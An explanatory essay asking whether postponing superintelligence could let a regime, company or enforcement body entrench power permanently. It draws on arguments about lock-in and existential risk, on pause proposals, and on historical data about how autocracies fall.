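# Could Power Become Permanently Entrenched While Superintelligence Is Postponed?

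## What does it mean for waiting, or not waiting, to be irreversible?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and a growing number of researchers, politicians and ordinary citizens want them to stop, at least for a time. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty showing what such a prohibition could look like. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought a bill to the US Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial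 superintelligence* (2026), it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules. In this debate, a pause is any deliberate halt or limit on developing more capable AI, for a fixed or open-ended time.

Much of the case for a pause rests on the asymmetry claim, which says that people who postpone superintelligence and later regret it can still build it, but if they build it and it turns out disastrously, they may get no second chance. However, a surveillance state, a company or the authority enforcing the pause might use weaker AI to make its own power permanent in the meantime, and then waiting would have closed off options too. Comparing the two dangers requires care with the word "irreversible", which people apply to outcomes as different as a thirty-year dictatorship and human extinction.

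### Where the asymmetry claim comes from

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying advanced technology in general. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives.

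Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters far more than avoiding delay. Such a catastrophe would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, so nearly all of the future's potential value would be lost. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades, so delay loses only a tiny fraction of that value. On this reckoning, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years (ten million is one per cent of a billion). A figure in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) supports the same conclusion. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of humanity's reach, but each year of waiting loses only about one part in five billion of what is reachable. At that rate, cutting the risk by one percentage point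 is worth a delay of about fifty million years.

The conclusion is strongest for people who value future lives as much as present ones. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive loses more by waiting, because many of those people will die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom conceded that such a person has to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe, and has a reason to favour speed.

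When people now use this argument against building superintelligence soon, they treat lost time as the only downside of delay. But Bostrom's rule was to minimise existential risk, and a worldwide tyranny that became permanent during the wait would be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Suppose a pause lowers the risk from superintelligence by five percentage points but raises the risk of permanent tyranny by five. Total existential risk is then unchanged, so the ten-million-year figure doesn't support the pause.

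In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the case for stopping to a wider public with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In an online supplement, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they want people to take the time to do it properly. Meanwhile, medical research continues with help from narrow AI, and the dying can opt for brain preservation in the hope of later revival. This answers the worry about people alive today without appealing to superclusters. Hurrying would not help the sick if superintelligence killed them along with everyone else.

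Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the asymmetry to political power. They list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the dangers of AI, and judge that humanity can probably survive them. They consider AI capable enough to disempower humanity for good a greater and "more irreversible" danger. They also fear permanent authoritarian rule by whoever first controls a superintelligence. But people can survive under a police state without ever escaping it, so a danger that humanity survives may still be irreversible.

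In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, who has advised the US government on chip export controls, objects to how advocates present the choice as one between an enormous risk and a "cosmically irrelevant delay." Whether the delay is that harmless depends on how governments enforce it. The objection applies only to the inputs to Bostrom's calculation.

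### What counts as lock-in

Ord divides existential catastrophes into three kinds: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". A permanent tyranny would be of the third kind. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a collapse qualifies only if it is both global and irreversible; if people can rebuild, it is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. By the same test, a worldwide tyranny that later generations overthrow is not an existential catastrophe, however many people it kills.

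The most careful definition of lock-in comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*. Some important feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if two things are true:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, the uncertainty is much smaller, with far fewer possibilities still having more than a trivial probability.

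The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give, someone who had watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course. Suppose this observer gives a 50 per cent chance that most people will live under elected governments a thousand years from now. A coup that lowers the chance to 48 per cent has locked in very little, while one that lowers it to 1 per cent has locked in a great deal. The definition covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it includes both extinction and a protection of basic rights that nobody was ever likely to undo.

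Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered this definition but rejected it because it is unclear for whom change must be impossible. A ruling council might have full legal power to repeal its founding doctrine, yet consist entirely of members selected because they never would. The doctrine would probably last even though the council could repeal it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore define lock-in by how likely change is. They admit a drawback, which is that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of people who have thought for a long time and remain open to argument but are unlikely to change their minds.

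The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition available but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), his essay for the research group Forethought, argues that the term suggests change is impossible, whereas in some of the central cases powerful people could change course but keep choosing not to. Defining lock-in as a state that persists is also inadequate, because lock-in can involve continual change. Society might cycle endlessly between boom and bust within a narrow range. Or the United States rather than China might come to dominate the world, and the later course of history might still depend on who won even after the US system of government had changed beyond recognition. There is also no clear threshold at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or a reduction "significant".

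MacAskill prefers the concept of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily have failed to happen, that can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and that change how good we should expect the far future to be. This is probably the better concept, but "lock-in" is the word people use, and it does little harm if treated as a matter of degree. An unrecoverable loss is then the extreme case, which later people have almost no chance of reversing, either because they lack the power or because nobody with the power will ever want to.

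### How long is permanent?

A regime can last for decades, until a pause ends, or for as long as civilisation does, and it is easy to confuse these durations when arguing about entrenchment.

Totalitarian regimes have so far lasted decades at most. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives 12 years for the Nazis, 79 for the Soviets and 76 so far for the Kim dynasty in North Korea. Even a brief regime can do terrible harm. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. On Bostrom's accounting, a tyranny that eventually falls and leaves humanity's prospects intact is mostly a delay, though one that involves terrible suffering. Anyone who gives special weight to people now living will find that view far too cold, and will see a regime that lasts eighty years as effectively permanent.

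Lasting until the pause ends may not be much harder. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might need to last for decades. They would lift it only under conditions such as researchers having solved alignment problems (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) reliably for years. A regime that lasted that long would not thereby be permanent, since the Soviet Union also lasted for decades before it collapsed. But the regime would still be in power when work on superintelligence resumed.

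The last span is much longer. 80,000 Hours uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or millennia, mainly because nothing inside or outside it is likely to end it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are mainly concerned with values that stay fixed for at least millions of years.

Outlasting a pause is much easier than lasting permanently. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling in any given year, if it has not fallen yet, has about a 74 per cent chance of outlasting a thirty-year pause. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is roughly one in 23,000. For even odds of lasting a million years, its annual chance of falling would have to drop to about one in 1.4 million. So evidence that AI helps a government stay in office for another generation is not yet evidence that its rule is irreversible.

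Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, however, that an institution need not be perfectly stable from the start. It could secure a few decades, use them to extend its expected life to a few centuries, and continue from there, with no single moment at which its power becomes irreversible. A model that assumes a constant risk of collapse is wrong for such a regime, because the risk falls as the regime makes itself more stable.

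### What would a pause leave in use?

Many people picture a pause as a world of narrow AI, meaning AI built for a limited task such as recognising faces. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend narrow AI for medicine, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues makes exceptions for things like self-driving cars. These are rules about what people may develop, and they don't determine what people may go on using.

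The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in training) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Existing models would stay in use, including some whose training exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the cap allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about half a million dollars in 2025) would have to sit in a monitored facility, but the chips could keep running existing models.

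In late 2026, the existing models are general and work as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step direction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to a company announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). It can also control physical robots on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and on a public test with a simulated two-armed robot it outperformed most AI systems built to control robots. The term "narrow AI" therefore badly understates what a ruler would have during a pause begun now. "Pre-superintelligent AI" is more accurate, since it covers everything from face recognition to Fable.

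Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford pointing out that the companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. A ban on further training would not delete those models, so the companies could still have more powerful AI than the public does.

The starting date therefore matters a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long a human programmer would need to do the software tasks they can complete. The figures below come from Timothy B. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

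| Start of an imagined pause | Leading model then in use | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

That is a 180-fold rise in about three years, though METR's range for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the figure comes from self-contained tasks with easily checked answers. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can reliably finish in practice are far shorter, and that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening. This matters for political power because much of governing is messy work unlike METR's tasks, though it matters less for reading millions of messages and flagging the disloyal ones.

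A legislature could also set the capability limit below that of systems already in use. The Sanders–Casar bill shows how much depends on the wording. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The version introduced three weeks later refers to AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) is a hostile piece in a libertarian magazine, but it fairly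 points out that the sponsors themselves have said today's models can automate such research. A literal reading of the bill would therefore take the strongest current models out of use, while a loose reading would leave them all in place.

A lower limit on AI capability gives a would-be autocrat less to work with, but it also requires more enforcement. Scher and colleagues meant their treaty to take effect before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development. After that, they write, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, by more invasive means. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarises, found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI now does part of the research. A pause begun today may well come too late for controls on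 training to be enough. If so, it would have to leave models that can automate AI development with whoever holds them, or give some authority the power to inspect and shut down AI that is already running.

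## How could postponing superintelligence lead to a permanent loss?

The asymmetry claim runs into trouble if a pause can itself end in a loss that later people cannot reverse. The counterexample has six premises:

1. Governments or companies postpone superintelligence for years or decades.
2. In the meantime a ruler, a company or the authority enforcing the pause has pre-superintelligent AI at its disposal, or power over everyone else's.
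3. It uses these to take control of a country.
4. Its control spreads to the whole world, or far enough that no outside power can dislodge it.
5. Its chance of ever losing control becomes so small that the loss is unrecoverable.
6. If people had not waited, neither this loss nor another equally permanent one would have happened.

The first two premises would hold for almost any long pause begun now, since today's general models would stay in use. History offers many examples of the third, though without AI. Nobody has ever achieved the fourth or the fifth, and the sixth concerns a world that nobody will get to observe. The counterexample needs all of these last three premises, and establishing them is much harder than telling a frightening story about someone seizing power during a pause.

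### Three versions

Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument suggested that delay would do little harm, but he has since listed fourteen ways a pause could go badly. He doesn't assign them probabilities, but they include all three versions of the counterexample. The list appears in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. Bostrom mostly favours a short pause late in development over a long one early on.

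In the first version, a regime exploits AI that already exists. Suppose a government has cameras that recognise faces, models that can read every message its citizens send, and software agents that can do the work of clerks. A pause stops none of this, and the government can spend the next twenty years combining these tools. The closest entry on Bostrom's list is a pause with an exemption for national security. Work on AI then moves from civilian companies to the armed forces, where there is less transparency and democratic oversight, and the risk of an AI-assisted coup rises. This is worse than a pause that binds everyone equally, because the armed forces can keep improving their AI while everyone else has to stop.

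In the second version, a pause prolongs the world's exposure to dangers that better AI might have reduced, even if no one is exempt from the pause and no one's intentions change. Bostrom includes both dangers from the use of existing AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Even a small annual risk adds up. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, the risk is about 0.3 per cent over a three-year pause and about 3 per cent over a thirty-year pause. The risk from attempts to seize permanent power accumulates in the same way, whatever the right annual figure is.

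But this version depends on better AI making the world safer. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks superintelligence could eventually do that, but would not be surprised if the first years after it arrives were still dangerous. People could also use the AI they have during a pause to reduce the other risks, which would make waiting safer.

In the third version, the danger comes from enforcing the pause. Bostrom briefly describes a scenario in which a strong control apparatus is created for this purpose and the future shifts "in a more totalitarian direction." The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes one way this could happen. Surveillance needed to stop rogue actors from using dangerous AI undergoes "mission creep" as officials start using it for other purposes. thedavidsj warns that whoever ran strict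 worldwide chip controls might also be able to establish a permanent authoritarian society.

How likely each version is depends on the kind of pause, and Bostrom distinguishes three. A company with a technical lead could pause on its own until a rival catches up. This requires no enforcement body and ends automatically, but Bostrom thinks current leads are a few months at most. A moratorium imposed by one government could last much longer, and it raises the risk of a self-coup, in which a lawful leader seizes powers that the office does not include. An international ban with effective inspections and no military exemption might avoid that problem, but enforcing it could eventually lead to some form of global totalitarianism.

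Anyone designing a pause faces a trade-off over how strictly to enforce it. To stop generals from exploiting a military exemption, inspectors would need access to every army's computers, which would give whoever commanded the inspectors a dangerous amount of power. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

### A loss without a tyrant

A pause meant to be brief might turn into a permanent ban, or officials might keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Humanity would then never get the benefits of superintelligence, even if every country remained a democracy. This possibility, which is on Bostrom's list, contradicts the asymmetry claim more directly than any dictatorship would.

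Bostrom compares repeated postponement to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today." Postponement could become permanent even if nobody were inconsistent. Suppose the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, and so have good personal reasons to wait another few decades. When those decades have passed, a new group with the same reasons will have taken their place. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, but is more worried about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

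*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records an informal conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, who thinks politics would make it virtually impossible to lift a pause. But antra also expects that someone would defect from any regulation of AI training within three or four years. Both predictions could come true if the ban stayed in law while secret projects ignored it, but then superintelligence would arrive anyway. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but that humanity probably won't have that option because restrictions will be too easy to evade. If restrictions are that hard to enforce, a permanent ban is a danger mainly in a world with extremely tight enforcement, where the enforcers would also be dangerous.

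### Does tyranny need weaker AI than extinction does?

In *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, Edson Reistad argues that a pause protects people better against extinction than against tyranny. The essay's subtitle suggests that stable totalitarianism might beat doom "to the Finish Line". The essay appeared in February 2026 as part of the EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty (2026)*, an event where users may post rough or incomplete work.

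The argument is that tyranny requires less capable AI than extinction does. A stable totalitarian regime needs surveillance of everyone, weapons that can kill without a human operator, and AI that helps with internal security. None of these requires superintelligence, or even AGI. A misaligned AI would have to be much more capable to wipe out humanity, so as AI improves, it becomes good enough for tyranny first. If a pause begins after AI can sustain tyranny but before it can cause extinction, the tools of tyranny stay in use, so the pause lowers the risk of extinction more than the risk of tyranny.

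Much of this is plausible. Governments already use face recognition, and reading messages for signs of disloyalty presumably takes a less capable machine than defeating all of humanity. But "strictly weaker" oversimplifies how these systems compare. Carlsmith cautions against treating AI capability as a single scale that ends in superintelligence. Some narrow systems might help a terrorist design a pathogen but be useless to a secret police force. A pause could also restrict particular uses, such as autonomous weapons, while allowing more capable systems in medicine.

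The bigger problem is that the argument is about when tyranny becomes possible, but the counterexample works only if tyranny is permanent. AI that can help a ruler seize power may not be able to keep that power in place for a thousand years. The ruler still has to find loyal successors, stop officials from plotting and cope with unforeseen events. Permanence might require AI that a pause would forbid, in which case the pause would prevent both permanent tyranny and extinction.

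Lowering one risk more than the other is not a reason to reject a pause either. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pause cuts the chance of extinction from 20 per cent to 5 per cent and the chance of permanent tyranny from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. It reduces the risk of extinction much more than the risk of tyranny, as Reistad's argument predicts, and it also makes humanity much safer. To make this an argument against waiting, one has to show that a pause *raises* the risk of permanent tyranny by more than it lowers the other risks.

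Postponement could increase the risk by prolonging the period in which AI is good enough for tyranny but not yet superintelligent. On a fast path, that period might last three years. If a pause extends it to thirty, a would-be autocrat has ten times as long to seize power. This argument is stronger than the original because it identifies a risk that waiting itself adds. But the public also has more time to pass laws, build defences and remove officials who abuse the technology, so a longer wait is not necessarily more dangerous.

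### The black hole

Reistad also treats stable totalitarianism as a kind of black hole that a society can fall into but never leave. If that were true, even a tiny chance of falling in would be alarming. Suppose a society has a fixed chance *a* each year of becoming totalitarian and, once it has, a fixed chance *b* each year of escaping. Over time, the share of years it spends under totalitarian rule approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *b* is zero, this is 100 per cent however small *a* is, because the society must fall in sooner or later and then stays there.

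The result depends almost entirely on *b*. Suppose a society has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of becoming totalitarian. If such regimes last 80 years on average, as the Soviet record suggests they might, the society spends about 7 per cent of its time under them. If they last 10,000 years, it spends about 91 per cent. The conclusion can be grim even if the chance of escape isn't zero, but that chance has to be far lower than any in the historical record. Setting it to zero assumes that totalitarianism would be permanent, which is what needs to be shown.

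Existing surveillance tools give some reason to doubt that it would get so low. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, points out that false alarms create grievances and overwhelm the security services, while missed threats can leave a ruler with "a comforting but false sense of stability". Opponents may also learn to organise in ways the system does not detect.

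The black-hole reasoning also generalises too quickly from one country to the world. While other countries remain strong and independent, one of them might invade a totalitarian state, outcompete it or shelter its exiles, so the state's chance of falling cannot be zero unless it has somehow removed those threats. As 80,000 Hours explains, the economist Bryan Caplan's worry about stable totalitarianism always concerned a global regime. Caplan thought this outcome more likely if the world moved towards a single government. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* adds that a regime would have to end internal resistance and social change as well as competition from abroad, and that none has come close to doing so.

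The Center on Long-Term Risk outlines two ways AI could spread totalitarianism from one country to the world. AI might give totalitarian states enough of a military and economic advantage to conquer other countries, or make surveillance and persuasion so effective that their system spreads by soft power. But the centre is discussing transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, and a pause might well rule out the versions powerful enough for conquest. A permanent tyranny in one country would be appalling for everyone who lived there, but it would not be an existential catastrophe while the rest of humanity stayed free.

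### Would it have happened anyway?

If the Kim dynasty still rules North Korea thirty years into a pause, that won't be a cost of the pause unless faster development would have ended its rule. The dynasty was entrenched long before anyone proposed one. A lock-in counts against waiting only if it would not have happened on the fast path. And if the fast path would have ended in some other unrecoverable loss, waiting has not cost humanity an open future, because it was not going to have one. There are four possible combinations:

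| | Fast path leaves the future open | Fast path ends in unrecoverable loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting leaves the future open** | No difference | Waiting saved the future |
| **Waiting ends in lock-in** | Waiting lost the future | Both paths lost it |

Only the bottom-left case is a successful counterexample. In the bottom-right case, the future does not stay open on either path. A tyranny may take hold twelve years into a pause, but without the pause, superintelligence would have killed everyone in the third year. People may still care a great deal which of these happens, since some would prefer any human future to extinction and others would prefer extinction to endless oppression.

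The version in which a regime exploits existing AI has difficulty passing this test. Without a pause, the regime would have had the same cameras and models, and probably better ones soon afterwards. Anyone who blames the postponement has to explain how building superintelligence sooner would have stopped the regime. Perhaps a freer country would have built it first and used it to protect people elsewhere, though a country with that much power could also have imposed its own rule.

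The danger from enforcement is more clearly a result of postponement, since without a pause there is nothing to enforce. But the mission creep that the Center on Long-Term Risk describes begins with the need to guard against dangerous AI. That need could be greater if AI develops quickly and more dangerous AI exists, so some of the surveillance that people fear from a pause might happen without one.

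Carlsmith is concerned that in a partial pause, democracies might restrain themselves while authoritarian states catch up and, in the extreme case, achieve permanent military and economic dominance. If the democracies would otherwise have kept their lead and used it well, this loss would result from their waiting. It would be delay-period lock-in only if the authoritarian states won with pre-superintelligent AI. If they won by building superintelligence, the case would illustrate the danger of stopping alone, which advocates of an international ban already acknowledge.

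Carlsmith also argues that unrestrained AI development can concentrate power in companies and governments, and that slowing down may give societies time to adapt their checks and balances. Waiting can therefore prevent lock-ins as well as cause them.

### Strong and weak asymmetry

The asymmetry claim has a strong and a weaker version. The strong version is that waiting is never irreversible, because people can always build superintelligence after a pause, whatever happens during it. Any version of the counterexample refutes this if it could really happen, even if it is unlikely. The idea that humanity can build superintelligence later relies on something close to the strong version, since it assumes that the people who postponed the decision, or others who share their interests, will still be free to make it.

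The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which is about environmental law and the regulation of risk, compares precaution to buying a financial option. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. A pause similarly delays superintelligence so that people can decide about it when they know more. But Sunstein adds that sometimes every choice risks irreversible harm. An option is also worth little to a buyer who loses it before it can be used. If a dictator takes over during a pause, humanity can still build superintelligence, but the dictator decides whether to build it and for whom.

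The weak claim is that waiting is *less likely* to end in an unrecoverable loss than building superintelligence soon. Scher and colleagues rely on something like it when they compare AI with a police state. The claim already allows that waiting might go permanently wrong, so refuting it takes a comparison of probabilities rather than a single scenario. The estimate for waiting has to include lock-in during the pause, a pause that never ends, and whatever danger remains when people finally build superintelligence. The estimate for building it soon has to include permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

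Refuting the strong claim does not refute the weak one, and thedavidsj does not assume that it does. thedavidsj judges that drastic controls would probably create greater risks than they prevent. If correct, that would count against the weak claim, but thedavidsj gives no estimates. Carlsmith shows that someone can accept the counterexample and still favour restraint. Carlsmith's most salient worry about efforts to slow AI down is concentration of power, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone can safely ignore permanent authoritarianism. But Carlsmith still wants humanity to be able to slow or stop AI development when safety requires it, and thinks that even a few extra years could make a significant difference.

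## What has ended entrenched regimes in the past?

For a ruler's power to become permanent, the chance of losing it has to fall almost to zero, so the ruler has to deal with every danger that has brought regimes down before. Between 1946 and 2010, foreign invasions, military coups, mass protests, elections and reforms from within governments ended more than 200 autocracies. Better technology would help a ruler against some of these threats much more than against others.

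### How long autocracies last

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, catalogued 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group its leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlive its ruler, and a country can pass from one autocratic regime to another without becoming free in between. Iran has had two since 1925: the monarchy, which lasted until 1979, and the Islamic Republic.

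The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was 8 years for military regimes, in which the officer corps rules collectively, and for personalist regimes, in which neither a party nor the army can restrain the ruler. The political scientist Tyson Roberts, writing for Good Authority, calculated the yearly chance of falling for several types of regime by dividing the number of falls by the number of years that regimes of each type spent in power.

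| Type of autocracy | Annual hazard | Half would be gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 12% | 5 years |
| Personalist | 6% | 11 years |
| Party-based | 3% | 23 years |
| Monarchy | 2% | 34 years |
| Party-based, with parliament choosing the leader | under 1% | more than 69 years |

The figure for monarchies comes from Geddes and colleagues, and the last column assumes that the hazard never changes. Roberts argues that party-based regimes last because they share power among many people who all gain from keeping the party in office. A leader chosen by parliament depends on those people even more. Singapore and Botswana are examples, though some analysts consider both countries democratic. Stable countries may also be more likely to build strong parties, so power-sharing may not be the whole explanation. Still, on the record so far, a ruler who takes all power makes the regime more fragile.

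More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led straight to another autocracy. The median unbroken period a country spent under autocracy of any kind was 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy. This longer figure also matters when considering permanent tyranny, because a world that passed from one tyranny to the next forever would have lost its future even if no single regime lasted.

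### Defeat from outside

Nazi Germany, the clearest case, fell as soon as it did because Hitler chose to fight enemies who could crush it. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan writes that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition after becoming dictator. Caplan sees every reason to think that Hitler would have stayed in power for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted.

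Such defeats have since become rare. Geddes and colleagues list only three regimes that fell to foreign occupation alone: those of the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003.

Foreign forces can also remove a ruler without ending the regime. In January 2026 a US military operation captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. In late October Rodríguez promised elections under a new electoral authority but set no date, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). Her government has been negotiating with the opposition since August, and the US State Department expects her to give up the presidency in 2027. The opposition leader María Corina Machado returned in the same week as Rodríguez's promise, after ten months abroad, according to Noticias RCN's *Delcy Rodríguez prometió elecciones limpias en Venezuela*.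 Venezuela may still become a democracy. But Geddes and colleagues normally record a change of leader, not of regime, when the successor comes from the old leader's inner circle, so by that test the regime survived Maduro's capture.

### Coups and splits among the powerful

Autocrats have lost power to coups more often than to anything else. But a coup may change little for everyone else, as in Bolivia. In 1964 General René Barrientos seized power there with the support of a populist faction of the army. After Barrientos died in 1969, General Alfredo Ovando pushed aside the civilian successor and set up a junta of senior officers. In 1971 Hugo Banzer, an exiled former colonel, overthrew the junta. Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in those seven years, none of them democratic.

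A ruler who expects a coup has good reason to fight to keep power. Among personalist rulers who lost power, 69 per cent were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Perhaps for that reason, force brought down more than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell. Democracy followed fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force, but nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or a change of rules. Geddes and colleagues caution that they did not control for other differences between the countries, so whatever makes democracy unlikely may also cause the violence.

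### Mass revolt

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Erica Chenoweth, 2020) examined 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. Of the campaigns that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded within a year of their peak, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

An unarmed crowd wins when the people a ruler depends on stop cooperating, since it cannot defeat an army itself. Serbian security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators in 2000. In Sudan in 2019, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating, and Omar al-Bashir fell. Larger crowds make such defections more likely, partly because they include a wider range of people.

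Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. In the 1990s 65 per cent of them succeeded, but since 2010 fewer than 34 per cent have, compared with 8 per cent of violent campaigns. Chenoweth grants that governments have probably learned to counter them, for instance by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence too early, but attributes most of the decline to the movements themselves. The average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but only 1.3 per cent since 2010. Recent movements have also relied on demonstrations and neglected strikes, which hurt a government more. If this is right, better organisation could reverse the trend, though it may continue if governments are simply getting better at repression.

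People have been rebelling more often, so rulers are not necessarily safer from revolt even though the success rate has fallen. They began 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from 60 in the decade before. Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* reports that revolts accounted for 4 per cent of autocrats' exits during the Cold War and 12 per cent afterwards. In 2010–2012, the years of the Arab Spring, they accounted for a quarter. Their share rose partly because coups became less common.

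### The death of a ruler

A ruler's death seldom brings down a regime straight away. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) describes a study by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 per cent of cases the regime was still intact through the following year; Bolivia in 1969 looks like one of the exceptions. Writing for Good Authority, they add that coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years in which a ruler died, compared with 32 per cent when rulers left in other ways. According to research described in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), rulers of personalist (one-man) regimes who have been in office for twenty years mostly leave by dying, and their regimes usually survive.

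A year or even five is too short to judge what a leader's death does to a totalitarian state. The deaths of Stalin and Mao Zedong reduced their regimes' control over ordinary people without ending either regime. After Stalin died in 1953, the Communist Party kept power for another 38 years, but his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had in effect privatised farming and let people lead fairly normal lives, and the Chinese party has never lost power.

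### Economic failure and reform from within

Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, reviewed two decades of research and found strong evidence that regime changes of all kinds are more likely during economic downturns. Geddes and colleagues later pointed out that some well-known work suggesting that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships had counted only transitions to democracy, so it missed the cases in which one dictatorship replaced another.

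Caplan doubts that economic failure explains the end of Soviet and Maoist totalitarianism. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He argues that the reforms came because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for totalitarianism. The two views are compatible if a downturn mainly threatens rulers who have to keep their supporters well paid, and is less of a threat to rulers who can terrify them.

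The Soviet Union ended because moderate reforms got out of control. As the veterans of Stalin's time grew old, the Communist Party struggled to find a reliable one to lead it, and in 1985 it appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54 and began the reforms. The communist governments of eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan thinks the party could have avoided this by considering only hardliners for leader.

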